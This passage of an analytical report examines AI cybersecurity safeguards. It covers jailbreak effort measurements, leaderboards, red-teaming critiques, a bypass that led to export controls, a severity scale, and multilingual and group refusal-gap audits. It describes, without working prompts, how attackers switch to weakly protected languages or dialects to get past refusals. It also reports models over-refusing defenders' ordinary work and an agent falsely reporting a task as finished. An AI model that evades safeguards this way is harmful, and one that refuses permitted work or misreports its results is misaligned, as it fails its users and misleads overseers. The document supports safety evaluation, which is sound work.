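Guo and colleagues scored each detector by its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged requests that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious requests that the detector flagged. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect detector scores 1.

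BlueCodeAgent scored 1.00 and 0.99 on two sets of malicious requests mixed with harmless ones. A panel of three commercial and open models, which discussed each request and voted, scored 0.92 and 0.90. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter from Meta, scored 0.18 and 0.79. The test requests concerned families of malware that were absent from the library, so BlueCodeAgent was not simply recognizing old examples. Its advantage over the unaided model was larger when the library covered the same families. On one set, F1 rose by 0.34 with familiar malware and by 0.23 with unfamiliar malware, so red-team findings help most against attacks that resemble the ones the team found.

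The near-perfect scores owe much to the choice of harmless requests, which were ordinary programming exercises. A request to sort a list is easy to distinguish from a request for ransomware. The hospital analyst's dual-use question about persistence would be a much harder test.

In another experiment, BlueCodeAgent had to decide whether a piece of code contained a security flaw, and the safe samples were repaired versions of the flawed ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its underlying model, it scored 0.77, against 0.75 for Claude alone, and wrongly flagged 50 of the 140 safe samples. Finding flaws in code is a different task from spotting malicious requests, but the drop in performance suggests that detection is much harder when the two categories look alike.

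### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

Nobody has published a test showing that a leading model cannot be broken, so testers increasingly report how long it took to break one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks unlocked was about as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

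The time needed to jailbreak some models had risen sharply. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, where developers have invested most. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

Other subjects had much weaker protection. In a talk that same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reported that defeating the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). The results for biology therefore cannot be assumed to apply to malware or phishing. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Safeguards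 had improved where companies had spent time and money on them, and a developer cannot expect a smarter model to be safer without that work.

In spring 2026, the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept the institute from checking how well the final ones worked, so there is no public confirmation that the weakness was fixed.

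The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic does not say how many hours or attempts the tests involved, so they cannot be compared with the British ones.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures the effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues combined publicly known jailbreaking methods in 1,000 random ways and then in 500 ways that experts chose. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects, including cyberattacks.

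| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table shows that some companies had left their models open to attacks that others already knew how to stop. It is weaker evidence about the two models with no failures, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the target's replies. They therefore call their test a minimal standard. Any model that fails it is badly protected, and even one that passes may be vulnerable.

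The FAR.AI test did not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the British testers had found one in six hours that spring. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but the British experts could also study the model's replies and try again, which the FAR.AI test did not allow. Timm and colleagues also excluded an automated method, announced by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

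### What it means when every attack fails

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get malware from a model and every one fails. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures in a row, statisticians set the chance of that result at 5% and solve for p. For large n, the answer is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, that is 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

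A rate of 0.1% is less reassuring for a chatbot with many users, because it would still allow 1,000 successes in a million attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a success. The result would still apply only to the kinds of attack the team had tried.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but red-team attempts rarely are. If one tester sends 3,000 slight variations on one idea, and the model's training happens to cover that idea, all 3,000 will fail. They provide little more evidence than a handful would.

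Real attackers depart from the assumption in a more dangerous way, because they can study a refusal and change the next request. Their chance of success may therefore rise with every attempt. They can also reuse and share whatever works. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak after 5,000 failures, the success rate for the next 5,000 attempts may be close to 100%.

The FAR.AI results show how much the choice of attacks matters, even without any learning. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the experts chose. An estimate based on random attacks would have greatly understated the success rate of anyone with the experts' knowledge. For Claude Fable 5, the rule of three puts the rate for random combinations below 0.3%, but that limit does not apply to someone who chooses attacks well or adapts them.

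The assumption of a constant rate also ignores that developers learn. They can suspend an account after repeated attempts, or retrain a filter once they discover a jailbreak. The time an expert takes to find the first universal jailbreak, and the time the developer then takes to stop it, are more informative than a percentage. But the search time depends on the skill and luck of a few testers. Anthropic's testers spent roughly 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in its newest filter design, which is good evidence that the filter is hard to beat, but that figure can't be converted into a probability that the filter will withstand future attacks.

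### The charge of security theater

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked whether AI red-teaming had become security theater, a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises: the one at DEF CON, and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found harmful or risky behavior, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

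That fact alone does not prove the exercises were useless, since a company may fix a fault and then release the model. But outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had fixed anything. The companies had no standard way to report what they tested, what they found or how they responded. Only half of the exercises produced public examples of the harmful behavior. One company released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, but nobody published the full cost of an exercise.

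Feffer and colleagues also see a conflict of interest. A company's own red team may never recommend canceling a release, and outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to force it.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found that most dealt with content people disagree about, such as offensive language. Only 19 dealt purely with dangers that the reviewers think everyone would recognize, such as leaks of private data and material for phishing attacks.

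Their conclusion is milder than the phrase "security theater" suggests. They object to treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk, but accept that companies may use it well in private. In all six cases, it had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want the companies to answer questions about each exercise, including which version of the model the team attacked, what resources it had, what counted as success, and who was responsible for fixing the problems it found.

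Critics writing in 2025 thought red-teaming was too narrow and came too late. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the people and software around it. They want red teams involved from the moment somebody proposes a product, when the teams can still ask whether it needs AI at all and how someone might misuse it. By the time a model is ready for testing, its developer has already made those decisions.

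*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI red-teaming with red-teaming in computer security, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional ones. The AI teams always attacked an AI component, but did not report several stages that are routine in computer security, such as agreeing on the rules beforehand or scanning the system for weak points. None of the traditional teams reported attacking an AI component. Since criminals will use whichever part is weakest, Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge. Others reply that AI is different enough to need its own institutions, and that the habits of computer security could hold the field back while it is changing quickly.

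Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that programmers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, while many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. When a red team reports such a weakness, developers may only be able to add another layer of protection around it. Publishing the details is also riskier when the weakness will remain.

Interviews with red-teamers suggest that organizations can waste even good findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) spoke to 17 practitioners in China, more than half of whom had been red-teaming for under a year. They describe resistance and inertia inside companies, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody saw until after release. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they want testing throughout development. They recruited this small sample partly through participants' contacts, so it can show that these problems exist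 but not how common they are.

Microsoft's practice of attacking whole products, including the ordinary software in them, addresses much of the complaint that red-teaming is too narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system will ever be secure, so red-teaming should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, rather than to prove the system secure. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can raise the cost that far even though each round leaves some faults.

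The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for safeguards. It expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper and more widely available over time, whatever the leading companies do. Good safeguards on the strongest models can delay this, giving defenders time to prepare. On this view, increasing the time needed to find a jailbreak from 10 minutes to seven hours is worthwhile, even though testers found one in both cases.

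These replies are convincing that red-teaming can improve a product, but less convincing on the complaint about reporting. A developer can still announce that experts tested its model without saying how long they had or whether anyone checked the fixes, as the incomplete record for GPT-5.5 shows. There have been some steps toward better reporting, though none binds developers. The institute published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and has since worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how people should disclose ways around them. Timm and colleagues have published their standard, so anyone can see what a model had to withstand.

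### The Fable 5 episode

Red-team findings did not keep any model in Feffer and colleagues' study off the market. In June 2026, however, one bypass led to the withdrawal of two models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. In the month before, it had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12.

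The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on leading AI models.

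Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It gave the same tasks to other models to find out what the bypass had added to an attacker's abilities. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration.

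Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers had been blocking as part of their safety margin. The comparison with other models is a good test of uplift, but Anthropic had the most to gain from a harmless verdict. Amazon or the government could at least check the claim, because Anthropic named the models.

Even so, Anthropic trained its stricter classifier to block the technique, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

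If Anthropic's tests were right, the repair hardly hindered attackers, who could have used any of the eight other models. But it caused more false positives for programmers. The repair may have been worth making to get the controls lifted, even if it did little to prevent cyberattacks.

The government's position was also defensible. On June 12, it knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards on one of the most capable hacking tools in existence three days after its release. The two sides had no agreed way to judge whether this was a small failure or the first sign of a large one, and the comparison with weaker models came later.

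Anthropic responded by offering government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. It also opened a program for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. These measures should help the company and the government learn of the next bypass sooner, but the two would still need to agree on how serious it was.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with its partners to help with that. It published an early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, after Fable 5 returned. This version has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are only informative to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The rating begins with scores on four axes.

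| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works for a single software flaw | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
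| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompter could use might still produce something that would impress a professional hacker.

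The four scores add up to a provisional level, except that a finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. For example, the jailbreak might have revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, which would be an emergency even if the technique never worked again. It might also exploit something so basic to the model that a repair would take a long time, or become more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

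The famous flaw in Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, which affected a widely used logging program and became public in December 2021. In two of the examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model that month and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can yet do. In a third, someone does the same with a present-day model, and the rating drops from severe to zero because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

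By this reasoning, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain because the other models could produce the same results. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government would have had a reason to run that comparison first.

If severity is measured against existing tools, however, a jailbreak becomes less severe when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers as a whole then have more help. A jailbreak that produces convincing phishing emails will also score low on capability gain if weaker models can write them, no matter how many people the emails deceive.

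## The case for auditing training data and outputs for bias

A bias audit checks whether a safeguard works equally well for everyone, whereas a red team only needs to find one way past it. Supporters of bias audits argue that a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests on average and still do badly in one language, or when a request concerns one group of people. Attackers can then use the language in which the model refuses least. Speakers of that language also suffer more than others, because criminals who want to defraud Hausa speakers, for example, need messages in Hausa.

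Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 80% in a second language, and 98% of harmful requests arrive in English. Its average refusal rate is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 80%, or 94.7%, which almost completely hides the fact that an attacker who switches to the second language is refused only 80% of the time.

Real gaps between languages can be larger. In *LSR* (2026), a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in West African languages, the model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Yoruba has the most text online of the four African languages, and Igala has very little. The test used only 14 requests in each language, so a single answer changes a rate by seven points. It also covered general harms, not phishing or malware in particular.

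### What a dataset audit examines

Uneven training data can make a model behave unevenly, so an auditor counts how much of the data comes from each language and region and checks which kinds of software it covers. A classifier trained on thousands of malicious Windows programs and only a few malicious phone apps will probably recognize the Windows programs better.

The auditor also examines what the developer removed. Developers filter out text that looks badly written or offensive, and these filters make mistakes. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías cite research that found these filters disproportionately discard African American English. The dialect made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

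Auditors ask who decided which examples count as malicious and how often those labelers agreed. The usual measure of agreement among several labelers is Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance. If labelers agree 90% of the time but would agree 80% of the time by chance, κ is only 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because even careless labelers will usually agree when nearly every answer in a test is a refusal.

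*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) audited 13 public collections of requests for malicious code, which researchers use to test whether models refuse. None reported a statistic for agreement between raters on its refusal labels. This is a serious omission, because the security experts in *CyberDualEval* gave matching scores only about half the time.

The 13 collections ranged from 100 to 12,662 requests, and each had its own malware categories. Young and Moody combined these into a list of 22 and found several with little coverage, including attacks on firmware (the software built into devices), attacks on internet-connected appliances, and supply-chain attacks, in which criminals hide malicious code in software that other people install. A model could do well on all of the collections and still help with these attacks. Young and Moody also warn against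 comparing refusal rates across collections, since the requests and labeling methods differ.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A dataset audit may lead a developer to add text in a neglected language or remove dangerous material. Removing material from a huge collection usually takes more than one step. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a blocklist first flags documents that contain suspicious terms, and a classifier then checks only those documents to determine which to remove. Training collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a simple first check saves computation, as it does in live filters.

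Filtering training data is attractive mainly because it is hard to undo. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can weaken its refusals with further training, but cannot easily restore knowledge that was filtered out. Developers can also try "unlearning," which suppresses knowledge after the main training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can quickly reverse unlearning, and that filtering resists such training better.

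Glarou and Jaggi then combined data filtering with periodic adjustments during the main training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. This experiment used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* used biology, so neither shows that filtering can keep a model from writing malware.

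Biology is also an easier case for filtering, because developers can use a list of species to decide what to leave out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is the preferred safeguard for AI models of biology. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

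Programs have no comparable labels. A backup program opens every folder on a computer and encrypts the files, and so does ransomware. They differ in who holds the key and whether the owner agreed, and neither may be visible in the code. A filter that removed all such code would also remove ordinary programming knowledge. If it removed only known malware, the model might still be able to assemble something harmful from the ordinary code that remained.

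*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but argues that it is the safer option while safeguards applied later remain weak. It suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one, made by adding the missing material back fairly efficiently instead of training from scratch. For malware, the company would then address dual use by deciding who gets the complete model rather than by judging individual requests.

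*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects to data filtering itself because whoever controls the filter can remove any information they dislike. Keyword filters are good at deleting particular facts or events, while filters based on AI models can remove whole ideas or viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset can also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing. These are good reasons to let outsiders audit what filters remove, even when the filters are meant only for malware.

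### Comparing matched requests

An output audit treats the model as a black box. Auditors write pairs of requests that differ in one feature, such as the language, the intended victim or what the user says about himself, and compare how often the model refuses each version.

The refusal gap is the refusal rate for one version minus the rate for the other. The ratio of harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the model carried out in one version divided by the share it carried out in the other.

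Suppose auditors send 1,000 harmful requests in each of two languages, and the model refuses 950 in the first and 800 in the second. The refusal rates are 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the model carried out every request it did not refuse, it carried out 50 in the first language and 200 in the second, four times as many.

Auditors need both figures because the same gap can produce very different relative increases in harmful compliance. With refusal rates of 55% and 40%, the gap is again 15 points, but harmful compliance rises only from 450 to 600 per 1,000 requests, or by a third. With rates of 99% and 84%, it rises from 10 to 160, or sixteenfold. The better the safeguard is in one language, the more an attacker gains, proportionally, by switching to a language where it is 15 points worse.

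Refusals can also vary with the kind of request. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of 13 models specialized in programming, which compared requests to explain malware with matching requests to write it. The models refused nearly all the requests for explanations, but substantially fewer of the requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points, depending on the model. A defender would want the opposite, since an explanation is usually less dangerous than a finished program. A test that averaged the two kinds of request together could give a model a good score and miss this gap.

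### Refusal gaps between languages

Few audits have compared how models respond to security requests in different languages. The closest is *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), which tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Fifteen of the requests concerned cybersecurity, a category that included malware, unauthorized access and social engineering. The study classified each answer as a refusal, compliance or unclear.

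| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Chance cannot explain the refusal gaps, which run from 40 to 93 points. Llama refused 93 of the requests in English but not in Somali, and none in Somali but not in English. If language made no difference, each of those 93 would be equally likely to be refused only in English or only in Somali. The probability that all 93 would be refused only in the same language is 2 × 0.5^93, or about 2 in 10^28.

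Harmful compliance changed much less, rising across the four models from 21 of 400 answers in English to 30 of 400 in Somali. Aya complied more often in English. Most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were incoherent, off-topic or in another language. Only nine of the 30 harmful answers were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma.

Dahir also tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and no other model did so for more than 2%. Much of the refusal gap therefore reflects the models' poor Somali. A model that cannot write a phishing message in Somali is of little use to a criminal, even if it does not refuse the request.

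For the cybersecurity requests, the refusal gap averaged 70 points across the models. Dahir treats single-category results as a rough indication because the samples are so small. The figure also covers only refusals, so it does not measure how many of the answers would have helped an attacker.

The greater danger is a language in which a model writes well but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries jointly tested for such languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones.

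The models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so an audit that checked only rare languages would have missed the failures in those two. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some of the other languages. The test included crimes such as money laundering but had no category for phishing or malware.

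The exercise also exposed problems with matching, because some requests meant different things in different countries. One was meant to ask for help violating copyright, but the poem was already out of copyright in Canada, where the reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked. Human reviewers disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. A gap of a few points between languages could therefore come from the grading.

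### Gaps between groups of people

Other audits keep the language the same and change the people in the request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 hateful requests and sent the resulting 32,800 versions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

All three models protected some groups better than others. They refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and much less often when the target was Taoist. Mexicans were among the three best-protected nationalities in every model, and Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. The models generally protected transgender people better than other men and women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Switching on Gemini's adjustable content filter at its "block only high" setting made little difference.

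Khorramrouz and Levy also found that attackers could exploit the uneven refusals to target the better-protected groups. That supports the auditors' view that a gap can weaken a safeguard for everyone. But all the requests were for hateful content, not phishing or malware. Training a model to detect insults against a religion may not help it detect fraud against its members. A matched test for phishing could use requests that differ only in the intended victims, such as students in one and pensioners in the other.

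In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured false positives as well as harmful compliance. They tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of English requests and collected more than seven million answers. The table gives the results for four models on one of those sets.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
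| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it carried out harmful ones was −0.032, or practically zero. Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen did well on both, so nobody can judge how safe a model is from how often it refuses. A developer who moves a filter's threshold still faces a trade-off between the two rates, but that trade-off concerns one system at two settings.

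Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against hateful requests aimed at disabled people. Airavata, the worst case, carried out 8.99% of the hateful requests about mental disability. Some models were also oversensitive to harmless text that mentioned a religion or nationality. An older Llama model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, the usual term for stopping one.

The false-positive rates are more reliable than the harmful-compliance rates. When a second AI model graded the same answers, its false-positive rates had a correlation of 0.990 with the first grader's, compared with 0.356 for harmful compliance. One Llama model's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% according to the first grader and 1.12% according to the second. The tests covered hateful and general content, so they aren't direct evidence about malware.

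### Dialect and stated identity

Haq and Saldías tested whether a model reacts to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete about 2,200 unfinished statements about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The experiment produced more than 24,000 answers.

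Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Stating a Singaporean identity reduced refusals by 1.8 points. When dialect alone suggested the same groups, refusals almost disappeared, and Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around the model's safeguards.

The reported counts support a narrower conclusion. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to supply the full request. Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black, 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the fall in evasions therefore came from leaving out the statement of identity, and African American English still drew slightly more evasions than standard English. Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, is the only dialect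 for which the counts suggest an effect of its own.

The requests were harmless, and the dialect versions were artificial and changed only the instruction. The study therefore shows that a few words about the user can change how a model responds to an ordinary request, but not that dialect would help anyone obtain malware.

### When the code itself is worse

A model can also treat users unequally without refusing their requests. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure programs when the instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a matched test that combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, including one with no details, and repeated each combination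 five times, for 30,250 requests per model.

In CrowdStrike's test, 19% of the programs DeepSeek wrote from unaltered descriptions had security flaws. When the description said the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike's "almost 50%" is the relative increase. The absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more flawed programs in every 250. CrowdStrike tried 120 altered descriptions, so a few would differ from the baseline by chance. The finding is more convincing because references to Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all had the same effect. An AI model graded the programs, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample that a person also checked.

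DeepSeek's model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, often after planning the program in detail. The researchers tested the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from its training. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political content may have taught the model to associate these names with negative qualities, which affected the code it wrote.

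This security audit did not test whether the model would help attackers. The victims would be customers whose software was easier to break into. Counting refusals would have missed most of the problem, because the model usually wrote the program instead of refusing.

### False alarms in threat detection

The AI models that companies use to detect phishing and malware can also be biased. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, had 170 legitimate English emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, and counted how often three models labelled them as phishing.

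| Model | False positives in English | Average in the other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

An office that received 100 legitimate emails a day would get about two false alarms a day from Claude if the emails were in English, and 24 if they were in the other languages. Staff who see 24 a day may start to ignore the warnings, which would let real phishing through.

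Machine translation of the emails may have caused some of the false alarms, since two of the study's three sets of instructions told the models to treat grammatical errors as a sign of phishing. Emails written by native speakers might cause fewer. The study also had only nine phishing emails in each language, too few to tell whether the models missed more attacks outside English.

There is less evidence about software. Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, warn that detectors trained mostly on English or Western material may raise more false alarms about apps from elsewhere. They add that biased labels could make a detector flag harmless programs or overlook real flaws in unfamiliar ones. Both effects are plausible, but Ahi and Valizadeh measure neither.

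### Whether an audit is a safeguard

Like red-teaming, a bias audit finds faults but doesn't fix them, so its benefit depends on whether the developer does. If a developer reports that its model refuses harmful requests less often in some languages but doesn't fix the problem, the report shows attackers which languages to try.

Repairs can still leave a model with far too little protection in the languages where it was weakest. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer refusals from English. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusal in English, and added it while the model processed requests in other languages. Harmful compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

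Developers can instead retrain the model on refusals in many languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) does this and also scores how correct the retrained models' answers are in each language. Without that second check, a developer could close the gap by making the model refuse nearly everything in the weaker language.

Equal refusal rates can also be equally low. In the invented example, the model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests in one language and 800 of 1,000 in the other, so it let 250 through. A model that refused 600 in each language would have no refusal gap but would let 800 through.

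## The objection that safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers

Security professionals also complain that the safeguards block network defenders more often than attackers, or at least hinder defenders more.

Defenders have to use the vocabulary of attack to ask about the methods they are trying to stop. They also work under time pressure. While an intruder is moving through the network, an analyst who gets a refusal must reword the request or do the work by hand. Most analysts can use only tools that their employer has approved, which often means a commercial model with strict safeguards. Attackers can prepare for weeks and choose any model that fulfills their requests. A safeguard that blocked both sides' requests equally often could therefore harm defenders more.

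Refusals can be more harmful when defenders automate their work. Campbell and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an AI agent responding to a break-in may fail. If the model refuses to analyze the malware, the agent may still report that it has finished and leave the computer exposed.

### Refusals at a student competition

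Campbell and colleagues tested the objection on 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B answered the requests.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates also varied with the wording and the task.

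| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such word | 11.2% |
| User claims authorization or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| User makes no such claim | 11.6% |
| System hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
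| Log analysis | 0% |

Students who said they had permission, or that they were on the defending team, got more refusals than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate it with attackers, who often make the same claim. When the researchers resubmitted refused requests without these statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

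Attack-related words explain only a small part of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 118 requests contained at least one of the listed words and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refused requests contained none of these words.

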